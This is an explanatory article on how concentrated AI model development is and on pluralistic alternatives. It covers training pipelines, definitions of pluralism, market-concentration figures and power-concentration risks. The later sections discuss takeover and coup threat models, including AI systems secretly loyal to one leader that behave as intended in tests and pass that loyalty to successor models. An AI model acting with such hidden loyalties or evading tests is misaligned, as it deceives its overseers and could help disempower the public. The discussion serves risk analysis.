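# Concentration of AI Capability and Pluralistic Alternatives in Model Development

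## What do concentration and pluralism mean for AI models?

The concentration of AI capability means that a small number of firms train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and most other people and institutions use what those firms offer. This raises the usual worries about market power. A further worry is that these firms choose the texts a model trains on and the behaviour they reward, and so determine much of what the model knows, which opinions it expresses and which requests it refuses. Pluralistic development is a loose name for attempts to give more people a part in shaping models or to represent them better. Some aim for a single model that can represent many languages, cultures and value sets. Others aim to have governments, universities, cooperatives or networks of volunteers train capable models of their own.

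Most of the debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model processes and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (or weights), which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run and alter the model. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached by a given date.

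### How a language model is made

Frontier developers publish little about their training runs, so a stage-by-stage account must rely on smaller, better-documented models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, including the individual filters and the number of days each stage took. The figures below are for its 32-billion-parameter version unless stated otherwise. A frontier model costs many times more, but its developers follow broadly the same stages.

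Work on a model starts with collecting text. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. Filters removed spam, adult content and pages with little real text, and a language classifier kept only documents containing English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced them to 9.7 billion. A second classifier graded the pages for quality, using question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations as examples of good text. The team then trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and sources, and used the results to pick the mixture most likely to do well on its tests. The resulting corpus had about 6 trillion tokens, 76% from web pages and 14% from academic documents.

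The English filter alone excluded most of the world's languages, and the quality classifier favoured some kinds of writing over others. None of this required anyone to state a political or moral view. Other teams choose differently. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a Swiss model whose corpus covers 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English.

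In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of this text, and its parameters are adjusted slightly after each error. Olmo's pretraining, with two short follow-on phases, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The whole process up to the first finished model took 56 days and comes to $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Building the pretrained model used over 90% of all the computation. The dollar figure excludes the team's earlier experiments on smaller models to find its recipe. It also excludes salaries, and skilled labor is a real part of the cost, since the report lists more than sixty authors.

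A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, turns it into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The Olmo team used about 2.25 million examples for the version that reasons step by step, and other developers' models wrote most of the answers. Choices about values are visible at this stage. For example, the team filtered out reasoning texts that reflected "Chinese political values". The four trial runs of this stage used roughly 37,000 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at the same price.

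The next stage is preference optimisation. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark one of each pair as better, and adjust the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. This takes far less compute than pretraining. *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of this method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, used about 209,000 pairs and needed about 40 chip-hours for a full run. Pretraining the same model on 5.9 trillion tokens, at the speed that Ettinger and colleagues report, takes about 214,000 chip-hours. That is roughly 5,000 times as many, although the chips may differ somewhat.

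What costs more thought than money is deciding which answer counts as better. For some 380,000 uncontroversial prompts, the Apertus team relied on an existing reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. For about 73,000 controversial ones it had a language model judge the answers against the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that the team drew up from Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building and tested in surveys of Swiss residents. Even the sorting of prompts into the two piles was a judgment. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba did it, and matched human labels 73% of the time; the human labellers, all from two Swiss universities, agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items. (Many developers, Olmo's included, add a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model mostly for answers that a program can check.)

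The maker then decides what to release. A firm that keeps the parameters to itself sells access through an app or a programming interface, and can change or withdraw the model when it likes. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, though the data and code may stay secret. The American public broadcaster PBS cites DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as examples in an explainer. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data, code and documentation, as Olmo 3 does.

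The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a model's values or find out where they came from. Users of Qwen can fine-tune it, but they cannot look up which texts contributed to an opinion it expresses or rerun pretraining with different texts. With Olmo they can do both, if they can pay for the computation. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, also considers open weights to fall short of open source AI because the training code and dataset are missing. Its own standard is slightly looser than full openness because it requires the dataset only where the law allows its release.

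### Firms, models and values

People use "concentration" to mean at least three things: few firms can train strong models, few models are in use, or the models in use express few sets of values. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

Models from different developers can behave nearly alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to models from many developers and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a short description of a line of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The similarity scores probably overstate the sameness, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*,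 Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8, the threshold the earlier paper treated as convergence. They also point out that nobody had measured how similar human answers would be. Even so, when they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Choosing the same metaphor is different from sharing a political outlook, but the example shows that the number of developers doesn't tell us how many different views their models express.

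Conversely, one maker's model can express many outlooks. While preparing their training data, Hernández-Cano and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 answer controversial questions under a range of invented personas, and under one based on the Swiss AI Charter. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) considers a similar possibility for organisations, in which a model would follow the decision policy of whichever one uses it. In one of the domains the paper studied, models that made similarly accurate decisions differed widely in how closely their process matched the policy, so a correct output is weak evidence that a model has adopted the values it was given.

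The number of models in use is also a poor guide to pluralism. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the systems in the Olmo comparisons, is a DeepSeek model built on Qwen parameters. A catalogue would list it and its Qwen base as two models from two firms, although both rest on the same pretraining run. The concern is monoculture, in which many decisions rest on the same model or on similar ones, so that errors and views coincide. A monoculture can persist after new firms enter the market. A dominant firm can also end one, at least on the surface, by making its model easy to steer, without giving up any control.

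### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

The most widely used definitions of pluralism come from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a query. If asked about lowering the voting age to 16, it would report that some people favour the change because 16-year-olds work and pay taxes, that others oppose it because they doubt the judgment of people that young, and that a third group would allow it in local elections only. The set of reasonable answers to a query *x* is called the window, *W(x)*, after the Overton window in political science, which is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant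 parts of the population would agree with it, and developers may add restrictions for safety. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. If they include too many, the model presents fringe claims as one side of a live debate.

A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or operator specifies. It argues for votes at 16 when told to reply as a youth-rights campaigner, and may well argue against them when told to reply as a traditional conservative. Given a query *x* and an attribute *a* (a culture, a school of thought, a particular value), its response must follow from *a*. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts cultural adaptation and personalisation to a single user as forms of steerability, which makes steerability the kind of pluralism that most resembles a commercial feature. Somebody still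 decides which attributes are off limits. Steering also risks caricature, since "answer as a Japanese person would" invites a stereotype.

Under distributional pluralism, a model's probability of giving answer *y* to query *x* equals the share of a population *G* that would give *y*. Suppose that in some country 30% of people support the change, 60% oppose it and 10% are unsure. Asked a thousand times, a distributionally pluralistic model would answer "yes" about 300 times, "no" about 600 times and "unsure" about 100 times. Researchers test for this by measuring the distance between the distribution of the model's answers and that of survey responses. Pretraining already pushes in this direction because it rewards a model for reproducing opinions in proportion to how often they occur in its data. Sorensen and colleagues therefore suggest pretraining on more text from the population one wants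 to represent.

This behaviour suits simulated surveys and social research. It would be odd in an adviser, who would answer yes to one user and no to the next when asked the same question. It also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them. The choice of *G* is contentious as well. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that opinion data reflect the inequalities of the society that produced them, and that opinions shift, so a model that matches a population today may not match it in a few years. Other kinds of pluralistic model also raise the question of whose judgments count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that every claim of pluralism should name its human reference: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

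One model may not be able to meet all the definitions of pluralism at once. If 95% of a population agrees on an answer, a distributional model will almost always give that answer, while an Overton model has to include the minority's answer every time, provided that answer counts as reasonable. Pluralism also isn't always wanted. For example, a customer-service bot should explain the refund policy in one way.

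### One pluralistic model or many different ones

All these definitions describe a single model or system. Pluralism can also exist across several models, even if none of them is pluralistic itself. Each model's answers would reflect a fairly definite outlook, and users would choose between models as readers choose between newspapers.

When a single model is meant to represent many views, its developer decides where the Overton window lies, which perspectives are permitted and which population to use as a reference, and can change all of this in the next release. With many models, no single developer has that power, but users may end up with whichever model flatters them, and the models differ only as much as their training does. Models from separate projects can be more alike than they seem. The answers used in Apertus's preference training came partly from Llama and Qwen models, so a Swiss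 public project's model took on some tendencies of an American and a Chinese company's products.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier hybrid system, Modular Pluralism, which joins a base model to several smaller models, each specific to one community, and uses another model to merge their outputs into one response. The paper's own method trains a single small model to produce the range of views directly. A community could in principle own and update its part of the modular system, but it would have to persuade the developer to change the single model.

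### The case for pluralistic development

The argument for building alternatives runs through six claims.

1. A few firms hold most of the capability to train frontier models.
2. This is harmful, or likely to become so.
3. The models now in use express a narrow range of values compared with the people they serve.
4. The data used in training shape the values that a model expresses.
5. Public, cooperative or distributed efforts can build alternatives, make them capable enough to matter and govern them well.
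6. Spreading the capability does not cost more safety than it gains.

The full argument requires all of these claims to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be about 26%. The claims aren't independent, and most are matters of degree, so this calculation only shows that an argument can be weak even when each of its claims seems fairly likely.

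Some parts of the case can hold even if others fail. If the concentration is harmful but no alternative is feasible, the natural response is regulation or competition policy. If models already expressed a wide range of values, more makers would still be desirable because a government or a hospital may not want to depend on a foreign supplier, but that reason concerns control and has little to do with culture. If training data turned out to have little influence on values, a model trained on text from a hundred countries might use their languages but express the same opinions as earlier models from California.

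Communities can also do this more cheaply by retraining the open-weight models that large firms release instead of pretraining their own. Almost any university department can afford the 40 chip-hours of a small preference run. This approach depends on later training being able to change a model's values more than superficially, and on the firms continuing to release weights.

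## How concentrated is AI capability today?

The case for pluralistic development starts from the claim that a few firms hold most of the capability to train frontier models. Published figures seem to support both this claim and its opposite. On the same scale, AI can look like a market with twenty equal competitors or like a near-monopoly, depending on whether one counts models, users, countries or the machines that print chips.

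### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with a hundred firms of 1% each scores 100, one with four equal firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

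Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the stages of AI production, from refined minerals to finished models. The data on models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Of the 164 frontier models in its 2025 sample, Chinese organisations released 79 (48%) and American organisations 68 (41%). These two shares alone give a country-level score of 48² + 41² = 3,985, and the other 17 models could add only about 100 points even if they all came from one country. Grouped by developer, the same 164 models score about 490, roughly the score if 20 developers had each released an equal number.

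| Market or count | Index | Equal-sized equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models of 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Requests on OpenRouter, July 2026, by provider | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure, 2025, by firm | 1,410 | 7 |
| Frontier models of 2023, by developer's country | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier models of January to July 2026, by developer's country | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, by firm | 4,174 | 2.4 |
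| Advanced chip packaging, by firm | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips, by firm | about 10,000 | 1 |

The country score for 2026 is based on only 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. The rise from about 3,000 in 2023 to about 4,000 in 2025 is better supported. A score by country doesn't measure market power in the usual sense, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American and compete with one another. The score is more relevant to a government that fears losing access to foreign models.

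The usage score of 1,149 probably understates how concentrated everyday use is. It is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many different models. No provider there has as much as a fifth of the traffic, and Chinese models together account for about 66% of it. But people who choose a routing service want to shop around, and the figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has around a billion users.

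### What a count of models leaves out

The sample includes 164 "frontier" models from a single year, which can't all have been at or near the highest capability at the time. Counting them gives a weak model the same weight as a strong one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some idea of how much models differ in capability. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, on which GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 162. Five days later, the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5, which scores 143. A count of releases would not show this gap, which amounts to well over a year of progress at the recent rate.

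Capability looks much more concentrated when we count only the strongest model at each date. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 18 models in turn held the highest score in Epoch's data. Three firms made all of them, with OpenAI responsible for 13, Anthropic for three and Google DeepMind for two. Treating these as market shares gives an index of about 5,600, more than eleven times the score by developer. This figure is rough, because OpenAI releases new versions often and some of the leads were within the margin of error.

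### Who owns the chips

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so chip ownership is a more direct measure than cloud market share of who could train one. Three firms hold 63% of the cloud market, but the figure is only a proxy for chip ownership because that market also includes ordinary web hosting and data storage.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated, and the concentration is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on chips Google designed. The other four companies depend mainly on Nvidia, which had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, according to the OECD policy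 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*.

The firms that own AI chips are often not the ones that train the best models on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, 0.6 million. These estimates are highly uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at over 15 million in January, so the five developers' combined 6 million or so was at most roughly two fifths of it. Most AI computing power goes to other purposes, such as ranking advertisements and serving cloud customers.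 This is somewhat encouraging for potential entrants, but even the smallest of the five had about 600 times as many chips as the public Olmo 3 run used at its peak.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies a direct competitor of its own AI laboratory, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Market-share tables don't show these supply relationships because they list each firm separately.

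*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) studies such ties, using a language model to extract relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Each link in its network runs from an organisation that supplies something, such as chips or money, to one that depends on it. The analysis focuses especially on loops, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. A loop can be a sign of a healthy industry or a way to inflate the companies' valuations. The network has gaps, because private deals leave no public documents and the search started from 36 large model providers, but it covers dependencies that an index of shares can't capture.

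Further upstream, there are only one or two suppliers to choose from. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into an AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. This seems right about supply risk but is less relevant to a debate about values. ASML's monopoly affects who can build a model and how soon, but it gives ASML no influence over which opinions the finished model expresses. The developer has that influence, and only a few developers make the strongest models.

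### Why the market might concentrate further

The best-known economic account is by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, and INET's *Neural Network Effects* summarises it with data up to October 2024. It starts from the structure of costs. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars before the first customer arrives, while answering one more request costs little. If *F* is the fixed cost of training, *c* the cost of serving one unit and *q* the number of units sold, the average cost per unit is

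*F*/*q* + *c*.

Suppose that training a model costs $500 million and that serving a million tokens costs $2. A firm that sells a billion such units has an average cost of $2.50 per unit. A firm with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $7. If the larger firm charges $4, it makes $1.50 per unit, while a rival that matches its price loses $3. Economies of scope add to these economies of scale, because the same model can do copyediting, coding and medical work, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

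The fixed cost has also been growing, as the computation used to train frontier models increased about fourfold a year over the fifteen years before the study. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, an article on an earlier study by the same two researchers, cites an estimate of $650 million for training Google's Gemini. It adds that 79% of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, so newcomers have less free text than the early firms did. Korinek and Vipra also expect feedback loops, in which a better model attracts more users, whose data help improve it, and a laboratory with a strong model can use it to speed up work on the next one.

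The advantage of scale may be smaller than in ordinary software. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and R&D, so *c* is substantial once a billion people use the product. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use many more tokens per task. Most of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs, and a follower that already knows which experiments worked may be able to avoid much of that expense.

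Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, is a separate route to concentration. Korinek and Vipra point to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, Amazon's ties to Anthropic and Google's ownership of DeepMind. A cloud company with a stake in one laboratory has a reason to offer that laboratory's competitors worse terms or refuse to sell them computing power, which economists call foreclosure. This doesn't always happen, at least while the cloud company earns more from renting out computing power than it loses to the competition. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind.

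Users can also become hard to win over. Switching between chatbots is easy, and Max von Thun accepts in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that models are increasingly interchangeable for most tasks. But von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, expects personal agents to make switching harder. An agent that knows its owner's preferences and acts through the owner's bank, calendar and email accounts would be much harder to replace, since a new one would have to learn those preferences and get the same permissions. Large firms can also bundle agents with products people already use, as Google does with Gemini and Android, Meta with Muse and WhatsApp, and Microsoft with Copilot and Office. The argument is plausible, and something similar happened with search engines and social media. But von Thun offers no data on how often people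 switch agents, and he concedes that the market for them is still competitive.

### Signs of competition

So far the market does not appear to have a settled winner. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%.

The brief also tracks the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. A developer is on this frontier if no other model matches the quality of its model for less. Eight developers are on it now, up from two three years ago, and they typically stay there for only a few months. This benefits buyers, but a cheap model of middling quality can qualify, so the eight developers do not all make the most capable systems. The OECD itself describes the market as "highly oligopolistic".

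Low prices are also weaker evidence than they seem. When several firms sell nearly identical products, competition can push the price down to *c*, so nobody recovers *F*. Korinek and Vipra saw something close to this in 2024, when some observers thought the leading laboratories barely covered their running costs. Such a market may stay competitive as long as investors keep funding it. If they stop, the firms with other sources of income are the most likely to survive. Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that these firms could then absorb their weaker rivals, as happened with American railroads.

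The lead in capability also changes hands quickly. GPT-4 had the highest score on the Capabilities Index for 352 days. None of the 17 models that led after it stayed on top for a hundred days, and Epoch AI gives a median lead of about seven weeks. In Epoch's later table, one OpenAI model replaced another in 8 of the 17 handovers up to June 2026, and the other nine moved the lead between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A laboratory can't expect to profit from one good model for long, but no firm outside these three has taken the lead in more than three years.

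Open-weight models matter most for pluralistic development, because communities can retrain them. Epoch AI measured how far they trailed the best closed models between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the strongest open-weight model and found the most recent date when that model was level with the leading model. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times on resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. On this lenient test, the average lag was four months. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. The difference in score averaged 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

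An earlier analysis by the same organisation, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so the lag may have grown slightly. The true lag is probably greater than either figure, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't train them on. The lag also varies by skill; Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

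For most uses, a delay of half a year matters little. A community that wants a model for schools or a health service in its own language can manage with one that is six months behind. But it can't count on the next release, because the strongest open-weight models come mainly from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing weights at any time.

### Access for selected customers

These comparisons all cover models that outsiders can test, but in 2026 developers sometimes offered their strongest model only to customers they had chosen. The clearest documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic announced that this model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners in the Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed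 around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests that the model found many of these vulnerabilities, although the count alone doesn't prove it.

There is a good reason for the practice, since a tool that finds security holes is safer in the hands of the people who can close them first. It also means that the developer decides which companies get a head start. The OECD brief lists selective access to the most capable models as a form of foreclosure that could favour large incumbents in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. A bank or software company outside the programme has to wait, whatever it is willing to pay. As the practice spreads, public rankings will say less about the distance between the leading laboratories and everyone else. (The political dangers of such a gap are a subject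 of their own.)

### Four possible markets

Whether today's competition lasts depends on developments that nobody can forecast with much confidence. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) reduces them to two questions: how interchangeable models will become, and how much it will cost to build a competitive one. The possible answers combine into four scenarios.

In what Gahntz calls "Generic AI", models are interchangeable and cheap to build, like medicines whose patents have expired. Many companies can make them, and the profits go to those who build applications. In "Brent Crude AI", models are interchangeable but expensive to build. Tokens become a commodity like oil, which anyone can buy from any supplier but only very large companies can afford to produce. In "Big AI", models stay distinct and each generation needs more chips, data and capital than the last. A few firms then earn oligopoly profits,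 and Gahntz argues that only this scenario justifies the current valuations of the frontier laboratories. In "Specialized Frontiers", models are affordable to build and general-purpose ones are much alike, but lasting differences appear in particular fields, where a hospital group or a machine manufacturer has data that nobody else can get.

The evidence so far differs across parts of the market. For everyday tasks, falling prices and a short open-weight lag suggest that models are becoming interchangeable. At the top, Mythos differed enough from other models that access to it was a privilege. Competing there looks expensive. By the OECD's figures, the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 stand at $660 billion. Together, these conditions would produce Brent Crude AI for ordinary work and Big AI for the most demanding work. Gahntz's grid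 allows this because it doesn't require the whole market to end up in one box.

For a public or cooperative project, the cost of entry matters more than interchangeability. Such a project could train a competitive model in the Generic AI and Specialized Frontiers scenarios, but in the two scenarios where entry is expensive it would mostly have to adapt what large firms release. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, so even a project that owned its data and model would probably still depend on Nvidia or one of a few cloud companies.

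## What could go wrong if a few firms hold the most capable systems?

A market with few suppliers can still serve people well. Two companies build nearly all the world's large airliners, and flying is safe and fairly cheap. Critics of concentration in AI therefore need to show why it would be a problem, and they have offered four arguments. They fear that the leading firms will overcharge or shut out everyone who depends on them, that one firm or a small group could overpower governments, that many decisions will go wrong together because they rely on the same model, and that a few companies' choices of values will become the default for a billion people. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

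### Economic power

The economic argument treats AI as infrastructure. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), most of the economic benefit will come from applications in fields such as medicine, logistics and education, which require data, computing power and a model. If a few firms control all three and their customers can't switch cheaply, those firms can charge more than a competitive price (economists call the excess a rent), refuse to serve a potential competitor, or change the terms after customers have built a business on them. Something like this last case happened when OpenAI changed the interfaces through which other programs used GPT-3.5, and hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

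Brookings also cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models were often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Brookings attributes their dominance to lock-in, but customers may also have paid for reliability or better results on hard tasks, and the shares are consistent with either explanation. These shares may have changed since. Most of the traffic on OpenRouter now goes to Chinese models, many of them open-weight, which suggests that at least some developers can switch from closed models.

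The main objection to the charge of overpricing is that prices have been falling fast, which is hard to reconcile with large rents. The best free models trail the leaders by about half a year, so a firm can't charge much more than that half-year is worth to the buyer. This objection is a good one as long as somebody keeps publishing weights. It is weaker for buyers to whom half a year matters a great deal, such as a bank that wants to find its security holes before an attacker does.

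Even a supplier that charges low prices can harm customers who depend on it. If a hospital's record system works with only one model, the hospital is in trouble if the maker withdraws that model, however little it cost. Dependence is the problem that a public or cooperative model would help with most directly, since it would only have to be good enough to switch to.

*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that in the longer term, automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, especially those with the best AI. Nobody knows when this might happen on a large scale. The profile cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but did not give the same chance to the automation of all occupations until 2116. If most tax revenue came from AI companies,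 governments would lose one self-interested reason to keep citizens healthy and content, which is that such people work more productively and pay more tax.

### Political power

Large companies have always lobbied governments, so a useful definition of extreme power concentration has to distinguish it from ordinary influence. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes one, taking power to be the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Under this definition, power concentration is extreme when AI enables a single actor or small group to gain enough economic, political, military or ideological power to severely disempower a majority of people. The new order must also be structurally entrenched, meaning that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

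A firm that became very rich and only raised its prices would not meet this definition, because it would not have disempowered most people. A government that used AI to silence its citizens but fell a few years later would not meet it either, because its power would not have been entrenched. Stead and Hobbs give several reasons why AI could make entrenchment easier. Rulers have depended on generals and officials who could desert them, and loyal AI systems could replace these people. Populations have had bargaining power because the state needed their labour, taxes and military service. Rulers also die and societies change their minds, but values built into AI systems might persist.

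Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how a private firm might reach such a position. Her argument has five steps:

1. AI will make cyberattacks, fraud and drone attacks too fast and too numerous for people to stop unaided, so police forces, auditors and armies will need AI for defence.
2. AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI, and progress will accelerate.
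3. When progress accelerates, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger lead in capability.
4. The leading firm's AI could then outmatch every human institution and every rival's AI, and governments would have to rely on that firm for protection, even against its own systems.
5. The firm could exploit this by training the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, or by keeping the best system to itself and developing weapons with it.

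Cotra accepts that the leading firms are currently only months apart and check one another, and calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. While this lasts, a government that distrusts one firm can buy from another, or use one firm's model to look for faults in another's.

Her reply is the third step, and some arithmetic makes it clearer. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a three-month lead is about 3.5 points. If AI-driven research made progress ten times as fast and the runner-up stayed three months behind, the lead would be 35 points, or two and a half years of progress at the current rate. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the runner-up might not stay three months behind. The leader's acceleration might run out and let others catch up, which 80,000 Hours also considers possible. Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on the speed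 of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Competition probably remains a decent safeguard if the takeoff is slow, but it could fail within months if the takeoff is fast.

One remedy would be to keep several firms level with one another, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe. She prefers two rules that third parties would verify. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop anyone from secretly training in something else. But the first rule, applied strictly, would have obliged Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos Preview as soon as its own staff used it to everyone, including people who wanted to exploit the security holes the model could find.

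A commenter on Cotra's essay, Linch, thought it much more likely that a government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and control their models' values and release. This seems a serious alternative to her scenario, because a government that saw a company about to overtake its army would have strong reason to step in. Nationalisation would not remove the danger, though, because the executive branch, which already commands the police and the military, would then control the same capability.

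### Coups and quieter routes

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, analyses how a small group could use AI to seize a state. The group could equally be company executives or a head of state and his closest officials. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. The report argues that this check would disappear if AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants. It identifies three main dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that help in planning and carrying out a coup.

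The 80,000 Hours profile, which Hadshar also wrote, explains how the loyalties could work. A military might train its systems to obey a particular official instead of the law, so that the official could use them for anything, including a coup. A secretly loyal system would behave as intended in tests, like a human spy, and could pass its loyalty on to the next generation of models it helped build. Hacking is a third route, since an attacker with a big enough advantage could disable or take over many military systems at once. The force needn't be large, since in several historical coups a few battalions succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

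Mature democracies almost never have coups, which is also a reason to doubt this risk. Armies have good reason to be careful about autonomous weapons, and a group that had seized one state would still face the others. According to the profile, no country has more than a quarter of world output, and no company has as much as 1%. One reply is that the historical record comes from a world in which soldiers could refuse orders, so it is weak evidence about armies that run on software. Another is that military rivalry could push governments to deploy such systems before testing them properly. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that the risk is hard to rule out, not how probable it is.

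Hadshar thinks power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she points out that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group with a huge, fast AI workforce might bypass them. 80,000 Hours published a scenario of hers in which elections continue and the candidate offering the most generous handouts wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe.

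More independent developers would help against some of these dangers. Detecting a secret loyalty in a model probably requires another model that is nearly as capable, run by someone with no stake in the result. A public laboratory six months behind the leaders might be able to do this today. After a fast takeoff, a six-month lag would leave it too far behind, so pluralistic development protects best in slower scenarios, where the danger is also smaller.

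### How experts rate the risk

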